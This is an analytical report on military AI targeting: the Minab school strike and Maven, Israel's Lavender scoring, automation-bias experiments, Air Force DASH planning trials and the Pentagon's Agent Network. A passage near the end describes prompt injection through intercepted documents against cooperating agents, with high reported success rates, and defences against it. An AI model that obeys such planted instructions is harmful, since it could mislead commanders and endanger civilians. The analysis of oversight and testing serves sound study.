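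The process may also have been too fast. Laurie Blank, a special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that haste can lead to errors, and that rushing to hit targets planned in advance is different from responding to an attack. The Minab building could not move, unlike the missile that the Patriot crew thought was coming at them. A surprise attack loses some of its value if the enemy has time to disperse, so there was a reason not to delay strikes on the first day. But Central Command could have checked targets more thoroughly before the war began, or left those with old data for later.

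The problem with this explanation is that the error had survived for about nine years, through several reviews that were presumably much slower. Another hour with the same file might have changed nothing. Extra time helps if the reviewer uses it to consult something new, such as a recent image, a public map or a colleague who knows the area.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, is one of the few critics to speak under his own name. He said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. His account suggests that the weakness in targeting began before both the February deadline and Maven's spread across the Pentagon.

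The most plausible explanation is that the data was old and that reviewers who might have looked beyond it were gone. Haste probably made this worse. The evidence that trust in Maven contributed is weaker, because so far it shows only what some staff expected, not anything they are known to have done. The people giving these accounts also have their own interests. An officer may prefer to blame the software, a contractor may prefer to blame the data, and officials who opposed the staffing cuts have a reason to stress them.

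### What evidence would separate them

The Pentagon may already have much of the evidence it would need, since the inquiry examined targeting records, communications and computer logs. The logs might show how long each reviewer had the Minab record open and which images they looked at. Haste would be a poor explanation if someone studied the record for 20 minutes and still approved it, but a much better one if several people approved it within seconds. Interviews could establish whether the staff who expected Maven to flag old data had stopped checking dates themselves, and whether their training had created that expectation.

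Investigators cannot tell from one building how much each cause contributed, so they should also recheck the other first-day targets. Suppose 2% of the entries that staff finished before the rush turn out to be wrong. A similar error rate among entries finished in the last few days would suggest that haste added few errors, while a rate of 6% would be hard to explain by the database alone. Even then, the entries finished later might have been harder cases.

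An experiment could avoid that problem. Trainers could plant outdated entries in a practice target list and randomly assign teams to work with or without Maven, and with one minute or ten per target. Some teams could also have public maps. If the maps raised the share of errors caught much more than the extra nine minutes did, the Pentagon would know that adding review time alone was the wrong remedy.

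### Checks added to Maven afterwards

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence on a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these checks had already caught some anomalies. The person gave no numbers, so it is unclear how many real errors the checks have found or missed, or how many false alarms they have raised.

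Even so, this is a sensible use of software because it gives people more time for the doubtful cases. Software does not tire after 900 files, while people under pressure skip dull tasks such as comparing the date of an image with the date of a database entry. If a check flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, staff could spend half an hour on each of those 50 in 25 working hours. Giving all 1,000 the same attention would take 500 hours.

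The checks still depend on information Maven can reach. If remarks like those of 2019 remain in an unconnected system, software that rereads the main database will not find them. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. That might well have identified the school, because it would have used a source outside the military's records.

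Staff now also have more reason to expect Maven to flag outdated data. If they therefore spend less time on the targets it doesn't flag, the errors it misses will be harder to catch. The Pentagon could measure this fairly easily by having people recheck a random sample of unflagged targets.

### Who answers for the strike

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. The contracts may settle who is liable, but an analyst at Central Command would not have learned from them that nobody was checking the age of the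 data. Palantir has since added a function roughly like the one those staff thought they had. This makes their mistake easier to understand, but does not show that the company had promised the function earlier.

The UN fact-finding mission considered the responsibility of the United States as a whole. In September 2026 it found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed war crimes by launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and Lamerd. The mission said the Minab school was clearly identifiable and that it had found no evidence of military use. In its view, the failure to verify the target was reckless, not just negligent, because the US had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

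That finding is hard to reconcile with staff being highly confident that they were attacking a Guard facility. The two are easier to reconcile if the command had the awareness, since it could have known that some of its data was old and that it had left out a routine check. A court would probably need to know who was aware of what. The mission's finding is not legally binding. Its evidence that US forces fired the missiles included media reports about the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry, so the finding does not fully corroborate those reports. The mission also noted that the United States is the only party to the war that has Tomahawks.

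The White House and the State Department rejected the report. In the statements quoted by the Associated Press, they objected mainly to the UN Human Rights Council, from which the administration had withdrawn, and not to the evidence about the school. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the Minab strike, although some Pentagon staff knew within hours that US forces had hit the school, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. By early March a preliminary review had found that the US was probably responsible. That month President Trump suggested Iran might have done it, since "other nations have Tomahawks". In June he said nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July he said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. By October the US had announced no compensation for the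 families, according to Jeremy Scahill of Drop Site News.

Admiral Cooper, whose command carried out the strike, also ordered the inquiry into it. In May he promised Congress transparency. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) describes senators' attempt in June to withhold the funds until the Pentagon submitted its findings. In September officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for several months. In October unnamed sources said that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing.

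The elections took place on 3 November. On 22 November 72news.ru, a Russian site relaying The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike. The Pentagon had apparently not released the report by early December. A House defence bill would require it to send the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. This may have little effect, because the 30 days do not start while the Pentagon says the investigation is unfinished. The Senate's draft has its own provision to compel release, and in October negotiators were still working on a joint text. Democrats, who have led the demands for the report, take control of both chambers in January 2027.

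## Lavender and the experiments on checking machine recommendations

Several reviewers saw the entry for the Minab school, and none corrected it. This one case cannot show how often people catch a machine's errors when they have to approve each recommendation. More evidence comes from Israel's Lavender system, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, and from experiments in which volunteers identified aircraft with a machine's advice. Accounts of Lavender's use in the war rely mostly on anonymous officers. The experiments measured errors directly, although the volunteers' mistakes harmed nobody.

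### How Lavender scored people

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender. According to the article's opening, which iSideWith reposted, his sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of AI targeting. They said the army treated the software's output "as if it were a human decision".

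Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and listed as many as 37,000 people, according to the summary in Fortune (2024). Its training data included some civil defence workers, so the software may have learned to treat their habits as suspicious. A person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appeared in Hamas files, or often changed their address and phone number, according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. Changes of address probably became a less reliable sign once the war began, because people fleeing bombardment also move.

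An officer still had to approve each target. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one source said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. Early in the war, the army did not require officers to check why Lavender had selected someone or to look at the underlying intelligence. Yet it knew that the system made what it regarded as errors in about 10% of cases, some involving people with no connection to a militant group.

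The 10% figure came from a manual check of several hundred randomly chosen targets about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff concluded that Lavender was 90% accurate, and the army then approved its extensive use, as Ynetnews also reported.

### The denial and the later reporting

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In November 2023, the IDF had acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article archived in the AI Incident Database. The two statements are compatible if those tools were for finding buildings and rocket launchers.

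The Post's reporting is harder to reconcile with the denial, because three people familiar with the systems told the newspaper that Lavender did estimate each person's likelihood of being a militant. The Post also partly corrected the impression +972 had left of the checks. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, a related system that mainly finds structures and equipment, could take from three minutes to five hours. Analysts originally needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and the army cut this to one at the start of the war. But a soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had sometimes attacked people without confirming the predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was a man.

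The 20-second figure was one officer's account of his usual practice, and other officers took much longer. Some units can skip an independent examination that a directive requires, so the military may be describing its rules accurately while the sources describe what people did. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems, but concludes that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) criticised Lavender and three other Israeli digital tools for relying on faulty data and inexact approximations.

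The Post also found that intelligence reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. One former official doubted that the people writing the reports always knew. A commander who does not know that a machine made the recommendation has no reason to check for the errors machines tend to make.

### A hundred errors in a thousand approvals

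If 10% of the people Lavender marks are not militants, 1,000 recommendations contain 100 errors. All 100 remain if officers approve every recommendation, and 40 remain if they reject 60 of the wrong ones. In both cases the military can truthfully say that a person approved every strike, so the approvals alone do not show whether review removed any errors.

Checking that the target is male removes only women from the list. If ten of the 100 people wrongly marked are women, 90 errors remain, so c, the share of errors caught in the earlier test for review, is 0.1. At the same 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 names would include 3,700 people wrongly marked, although the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

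The 10% figure is uncertain. With a sample of 300, for example, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 7% to 13%. The staff who did the checking may also have misjudged some people, and the rate applies only to the list at the time of the check. If commanders accepted lower scores to get more targets, the error rate would probably rise.

Each error could also harm many people besides the person wrongly marked. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimonies, told the Post that the army accepted about 15 civilian deaths to kill one low-level Hamas member. At that limit, 100 mistaken strikes could kill up to 1,500 other people. The military says its assessments of civilian harm follow the law of armed conflict.

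Lack of time does not fully explain a 20-second check. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the centre that produced targets. If each worked eight hours a day, together they worked 2,400 hours a day. Three minutes on each of 37,000 names would take 1,850 hours, less than one day's work for the whole staff. Five hours on each would take them about 77 days. These figures are only a rough guide, because the staff had other work and new targets kept arriving.

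### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults respond to a machine's advice, with 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. Then they had either ten or seven seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

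In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change it. The researchers described the source of the advice as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, rose to 25% for those who knew somewhat more and fell to 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine. People who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. These effects are small, and all the factors in the main statistical model together explained only about 2% of the variation in switching.

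The advice was often right, so switching was not necessarily an error. Among people who had done badly in practice, only about half of the switches that changed accuracy improved it for those who knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew most.

Harder rounds raised switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points. This is weak evidence about time pressure on its own, because difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, and the harder rounds always came last. A difference between seven and ten seconds also doesn't show what an officer would do with five minutes instead of 20 seconds.

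### The West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had some university education. The main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

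| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all counted rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, share of all counted rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The rates are adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, and their margins of error do not overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public).

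Kahn and colleagues call the last row "algorithm aversion", meaning that people reject correct advice from a machine. That probably overstates the distrust, because the paper's count of 1,592 seems to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, even those where the participant had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The 702 members of the public played 3,510 easier rounds and received AI advice in about four-ninths of them, or 1,560, which is close to the paper's count.

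For the same reason, the 8.3% understates how many wrong recommendations would get past a cadet. If a cadet's first answer is wrong and the AI agrees with it, the cadet doesn't switch, but the error still goes through. If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in the practice rounds, they would have ended with the wrong answer about 23% + 8% = 31% of the time when the AI was wrong, so c would be roughly 0.69. The same calculation for the public gives about 0.34. Both values of c are probably too high, because people had less time in the real rounds than in the practice rounds.

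The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The public's practice score of 52% was barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this effect. Knowledge and experience of AI also did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers had allowed for the other differences, which is harder to reconcile with the training explanation. Cadets were also more doubtful that AI is more accurate than people, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when many more people had used AI. A fairer test would randomly assign cadets to take the training before or after the experiment.

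### How far the results apply to war

A participant in the experiments can find the correct answer in ten seconds by checking the aircraft's wings and tail. An officer using Lavender cannot tell from a photograph whether a man belongs to an armed group, and may never learn that a decision was wrong.

About half of the advice in the experiments was wrong, while Lavender's reported error rate was 10%. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. If so, an officer who has just approved 50 good recommendations may be more likely to miss the next bad one than a cadet who has seen several bad ones in ten rounds.

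Workload was also very different. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the entire survey and received a small amount of course credit. Israeli officers worked through long lists during a war, and one told +972 that superiors were "always pressuring us" for more targets, according to Ynetnews. Participants alone at a screen had no commander pressing them for answers. But an officer who knows that a mistake could kill a family may check far more carefully than a volunteer. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger.

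The West Point experiment also measured only what people did with the advice they received. It did not test whether they would notice something the machine had failed to flag, which was part of the problem at Minab.

### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

Supporters of military AI argue that people make fewer errors with AI than without it. The Israeli military told the Post that its tools had, if anything, raised accuracy and "minimised collateral damage", but gave no figures. The basic argument is sound, because people make mistakes too, as the Vincennes crew did even though Aegis was right.

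Advice from an AI system can reduce an analyst's mistakes. Suppose an analyst working alone judges 800 of 1,000 cases correctly, and an AI system gets 90% right, with errors unrelated to the analyst's. The AI gives the right answer on 180 of the analyst's 200 mistakes, and if the analyst accepts half of those corrections, that removes 90 mistakes. The AI is also wrong on 80 of the cases the analyst had right, and if the analyst accepts its answer on a tenth of those, that adds eight mistakes. The total falls from 200 to 118.

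Yet the AI alone would have made only 100 mistakes, so the analyst with AI does better than the analyst alone but worse than the AI alone. If the analyst accepted 90% of the right corrections instead of half, the total would fall to 46, fewer than either would make alone. To judge whether human review is worthwhile, a commander needs to compare a person using the AI against the AI alone. A comparison with the unaided person is useful for deciding whether to adopt the AI at all.

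The software could also make fewer errors per target but more in total if it greatly increases the number of targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the Gospel produced 100 a day. If, hypothetically, 20% of the analysts' targets and 5% of the machine's were wrong, the analysts would make ten errors a year and the machine would make ten in two days. The machine would also find far more genuine targets, and Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America argues that this could shorten a war and reduce casualties. That is possible, but a lower error rate per target does not show that fewer civilians died.

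Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a better use of the time saved. It says that "in a perfect world" the software would handle the technical detail, leaving people to concentrate on decisions such as whether an attack complies with the laws of war. But commanders could equally use the time to approve more targets.

### The September 2026 hearing

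On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to secure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the armed forces or a company that sells these systems, so the hearing did not test the military's case.

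Steven Feldstein, the witness from Carnegie, had already commented on Gaza in the Post's investigation. He said the Israeli military seemed to have accepted more civilian casualties, and that this, combined with faster targeting and doubts about accuracy, led to more deaths. A more careful identity check would not have changed how many bystanders commanders were willing to kill.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes a similar warning about Iran from Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House, who feared that approval could become "a mere formality" as people came to rely on the machine. If the officers' accounts are accurate, Lavender shows that this can happen. The West Point results suggest it is not inevitable, since the cadets usually kept their own answer when the AI was wrong.

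### Ways to strengthen review

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. An officer checking a Lavender name began with the machine's answer. Both aircraft experiments had every participant who received advice record a judgement first, so their results cannot show how much this helps. It also requires reviewers to do much of the work the software was meant to save. A unit could limit this extra work by requiring it for a random tenth of cases, and then compare how often reviewers rejected the machine's answer in those cases and in the rest.

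Some research has tested the effect of telling reviewers how reliable the system is. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, while comparable members of the public switched at about the same rate under both descriptions. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random under either description, so responding to the label did not make the cadets more accurate. Such a label helps only if it is true in the conditions where people use the system.

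Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For Lavender, an explanation such as "shares a WhatsApp group with a known militant" might sound convincing without giving the officer anything new to check. A link to the group's messages would be more useful.

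Planted errors, like those in the practice exercise suggested for Maven, would measure review more directly. A unit could add 50 to a list of 1,000 recommendations. If reviewers reject 30 of the 50, c is about 0.6 for errors of that kind, give or take 0.14. If they reject only five, their approval adds little evidence that a recommendation is correct. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, because the tool would no longer seem almost always right, but neither aircraft experiment tested this. The planted errors would have to resemble the system's real mistakes, since obvious ones would make the test overstate how well reviewers catch errors. On a list of people to bomb, the unit would also need a completely reliable way to remove the false entries that reviewers approved, so running the test on a copy of the list would be much safer.

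## AI agents for battle planning: Air Force trials and the Agent Network

An officer has much more to check in a battle plan than volunteers had in the aircraft experiments, where they could check a machine's answer by looking at a wing or a tail. Even a simple course of action names aircraft, weapons, routes, tankers and timings, and one wrong entry can make the whole plan fail. In 2025 the US Air Force tested whether AI tools could write such plans faster than its own staff. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced the Agent Network, a set of AI agents that search for important developments and offer commanders options for responding.

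### The DASH experiments

The Air Force ran three two-week rounds of the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) in Las Vegas in 2025. The first took place in April, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The Air Force claimed afterwards that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

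The second round, in July, covered a single step called "match effectors", which means finding the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six companies and one military team watched crews work unaided, built tools to help them, and compared the crews' performance with and without the tools. The Pentagon's account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, with accuracy "on par" with people's, and produced 30 times more options than people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

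Major General Robert Claude was less enthusiastic when he spoke to reporters that September. He said staff had written three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. That is 400 times as many plans per minute, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. The general expected to need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to check that the plans were viable and to make the decision. He partly blamed the two-week deadline, which left developers no time to build in every check.

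His remarks are consistent with the claim that the software was as accurate as people, if people's plans failed about as often. According to the official account, one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time. The account includes a prediction that a single change to the tool's algorithm would have raised this above 90%, but the crews did not see that result.

The third round, in September, was closer to real planning. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had an hour for tasks such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Seven teams again supplied the tools. The Air Force published the results in January 2026 in a release by its public affairs staff (Henley, 2026, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

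| | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to known targets | Plan a complete response |
| Time, people alone | About 16 minutes for three plans | About 19 minutes |
| Time, AI tools | About 8 seconds for ten plans | Under one minute |
| Workable plans, people alone | About the same as the software | 48% |
| Workable plans, AI tools | 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |

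The Air Force also described the machines in the third round as "up to 90% faster". This does not quite match "under one minute", because cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves 1.9 minutes, but either figure is a very large gain in speed.

### What the 97% covers

The Air Force scored the plans itself, and the results come from the team that ran the experiment and is developing the wider battle management system, so nobody independent has confirmed them. The release does not explain what made a plan "viable and tactically valid", or whether the evaluators knew which plans a machine had written.

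The comparison is also between the best of several tools and the typical human. If the other tools scored, say, 60%, a unit that bought one would get far fewer valid plans than it might expect from the headline figure. The Air Force also did not publish how many plans the 97% is based on. If the best tool wrote 30 plans and 29 were valid, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to nearly 100%.

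Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave Breaking Defense several other caveats. The organisers had deliberately put participants under pressure and set problems outside their normal training. One participant was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants and the software all received about 20 pages of guidance and data beforehand. People forgot or misremembered parts of it when time ran short, whereas "the computer does not forget," as Ohlund put it in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026).

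Stress is a fair part of the comparison, because planners in a war will face it too. It is harder to justify using unfamiliar problems to measure what trained staff can do. A full planning staff with electronic warfare and naval specialists might have scored well above 48%.

The developers of the best tool had also standardised the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The planning time apparently excludes this preparation. In a war, the information would keep changing, so someone would have to keep preparing it or the tool would have to work with unprepared information.

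Weather is a particular gap because the third-round simulation could not fully include it, although Claude had cited it as an example of what the tools got wrong in the second round. Organisers instead announced effects such as a closed airfield manually. A tool might handle a closed airfield well and still pick a camera that cannot see through cloud.

Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The experiments are good evidence that software can write a first draft very quickly, but weaker evidence that it plans better than a competent staff.

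### Checking ten plans

Faster drafting helps only if checking does not use up the time saved. Suppose an officer needs four minutes to check a plan properly. Reviewing ten machine plans would then take 40 minutes, whereas staff wrote three of their own in 16. If the officer checks only the preferred plan, drafting and checking together would take just over four minutes, but the other nine would receive little or no scrutiny.

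Even if 97% of a tool's plans are valid and the errors are independent, a set of ten will contain at least one flawed plan 26% of the time. At 70% validity, the figure is 97%. People who write a plan themselves usually know which assumptions worried them, but someone reviewing a machine's plan has to work out the doubtful assumptions from the finished text.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third round, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her trust in the software grew during the experiment. This greater trust is a benefit if the software was as good as she came to think, but the release does not include the number of faulty plans the operators spotted. The Air Force could quite easily measure how well operators spot them in a future round by planting plans with known errors, as suggested earlier for target lists.

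### The Agent Network

The Pentagon launched the Agent Network on 25 June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The main contractors are Palantir, whose software underlies the Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, a newer company that makes software for coordinating agents.

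Lisbeth Perez of MeriTalk reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting", and that the Pentagon wants units to share agents over a common network instead of building their own. Several Pentagon offices have been building agents anyway. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a defence intelligence security official who does not work on the programme called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. A shared network might make governance easier, since one office could keep a list of the agents and their permissions, but it would also allow a single faulty agent to mislead several commands.

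"Within seconds" describes how quickly options appear, not the total time from sensing to acting. The Pentagon gave no test results to support the claim.

Critics also doubt that agents can do the work. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the technology company Infosys, argues that a language model can do only so much computation for each fragment of text it processes, so it will give false answers when a task needs more. This is a good reason not to have a language model work out a tanker schedule unaided, but an agent can avoid much of the problem by passing the schedule to ordinary planning software. An agent can also fail in a more ordinary way, which Sikka's argument does not cover, by reasoning correctly from incomplete information.

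The Pentagon says the Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. But this assurance does not cover the choices an agent makes before the commander sees anything.

### One request, step by step

The announcement does not describe the network's internal design, but published designs for similar systems have much in common. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) sets out one for the Brazilian armed forces. A coordinating program, the orchestrator, divides a request among specialised agents, each of which can use only certain data and tools. A person must approve any recommendation that would affect weapons or operations. The system has not been built, even as a prototype.

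Suppose a commander wants ways to stop a mobile missile launcher reported near a port. The details below are invented, and a dagger marks each step where the choice of sources affects what the commander sees.

1. The commander types the request. The orchestrator splits it into finding the launcher, checking its surroundings, listing available forces and drafting options.
2. † A search agent decides where to look. It queries satellite images, drone video and radio intercepts, and finds the launcher beside a warehouse. It does not open a liaison officer's notes, which mention that displaced families moved into the warehouse last week.
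3. † A second agent looks up the area in the no-strike database, which has no entry for the warehouse. It reports "no protected sites nearby", when "none on record" would have been accurate.
4. Other agents work out which aircraft could attack, with what weapons and how much fuel.
5. † The orchestrator combines their answers and shows three options. It drops a fourth, which was to watch the launcher until it left the port, because an old entry in the forces database lists the only suitable drone as unavailable.
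6. The commander reads the options, asks whether there are civilians nearby and gets the answer from step 3. He then approves a strike.
7. † The system stores the exchange. When someone asks about the port tomorrow, the agents may start from the belief that the warehouse is clear.

The commander reviewed the strike and asked the right question, but he could not have known about the liaison officer's notes. Braga and colleagues want every recommendation to come with a chain of evidence back to its sources. That would help with step 3, since the commander could see that the answer rested on a database search, but it would help with step 2 only if the display also listed the sources that the agent could have opened and did not.

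Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent that picks its own sources has in effect gained the right to make some decisions, because it determines what information the commander can reason from. Staff officers also leave out reports when they brief a commander, but the commander can ask them what other reports they had and may know from experience which officers are careless.

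An agent could equally improve the information available. An agent with access to the separate system that held the 2019 note about the Minab school could have read the note in seconds, whereas a hurried analyst would probably not have looked. But access would not have guaranteed that the agent searched there.

With continuous scanning, step 1 may disappear. The agents then decide which developments to flag to the commander, who has nothing to review if no alert arrives. A unit could check for missed developments by having a few analysts search the raw reports and compare their findings with the alerts.

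Errors are also more likely in longer chains of steps. If each of 20 steps independently has a 98% chance of being right, the whole chain has a 67% chance. Agents sometimes notice and correct earlier mistakes, so the real figure could be higher. But Braga and colleagues cite research in which agents performed satisfactorily on short tasks and significantly worse on longer ones, partly because they lost track of earlier information and partly because errors accumulated.

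An opponent can also exploit the links between agents. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an intercepted document, and the agent follows them. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which attacks on groups of cooperating agents succeeded up to 100% of the time when the software lacked adequate safeguards. They recommend that agents accept commands only from authenticated people in the chain of command, and that outside material be prevented from changing an agent's instructions.

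### Agents for units cut off from headquarters

A small unit whose radio is jammed cannot reach an agent that runs in a distant data centre. The US Marine Corps is among the services interested in agents that would keep working in such a unit. Its project of this kind is one of ten in *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In March 2026 the Marines also held a four-day workshop on generative and agentic AI. The agenda, *USMC GEN AND AGENTIC AI WORKSHOP DAY 2* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2026), included support for the targeting cycle and AI "at the tactical edge", meaning among front-line units that may have poor links or none.

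Some of the Marines' early work with agents was much further from the front. FedTech (2026) describes a five-month fellowship with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which one of the first projects built agents to automate much of equipment purchasing. An agent in an office can use a large computer and look things up as it runs, while one carried in a rucksack is limited to what the unit brought.

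Memory is the first limit. A language model consists of billions of numbers called parameters. At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, more than most laptops can hold in memory. Engineers can store each parameter less precisely, in half a byte, which cuts the total to 35 gigabytes but makes the model somewhat less accurate. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters would need only 4 gigabytes at that precision, but would usually be worse at planning.

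Speed is also a constraint, because a typical model reads all its parameters from memory for each fragment of text it writes. On a portable computer that reads 100 gigabytes a second, the 4-gigabyte model could write at most 25 fragments a second and the 35-gigabyte model about three. An agent that takes 20 steps and writes 500 fragments at each would need nearly seven minutes with the small model and almost an hour with the large one. Some models use only some of their parameters for each fragment, which makes them faster, but they still have to keep all of them in memory.

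The computer also needs power. If it draws 60 watts, that hour of work uses more than half of a 100 watt-hour battery, which the unit may also want for its radios. These are round numbers for illustration, and hardware keeps improving. On these figures, an agent in the field may take minutes over a request that takes seconds in a data centre, or give a poorer answer.

Even with a better computer, an agent without a link has only the data the unit stored before it lost contact and what its own sensors detect now. It cannot receive news that a friendly patrol has moved or that headquarters has cancelled a target. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a similar problem. Software that displayed the age of each piece of information would at least warn the unit's leader that some of it may be out of date.

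Braga and colleagues would limit agents at this level to alerts and suggestions, and keep anything that affects weapons under direct human control. This seems sensible for a unit that nobody else can supervise. An agent using week-old information may waste an afternoon if it is planning a supply route, but it may get people killed if it is suggesting a target.

The right comparison for such an agent is a unit with only a map, its last orders and the judgement of whoever is in charge, not a connected headquarters. An agent that retains every page of the orders and can compare three routes might well improve on that.

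### Why tests of agents are hard to rely on

The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for the Agent Network. Richard and colleagues asked how much confidence such testing could justify. They reviewed 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, extracted 240 separate practices, and interviewed about a dozen specialists.

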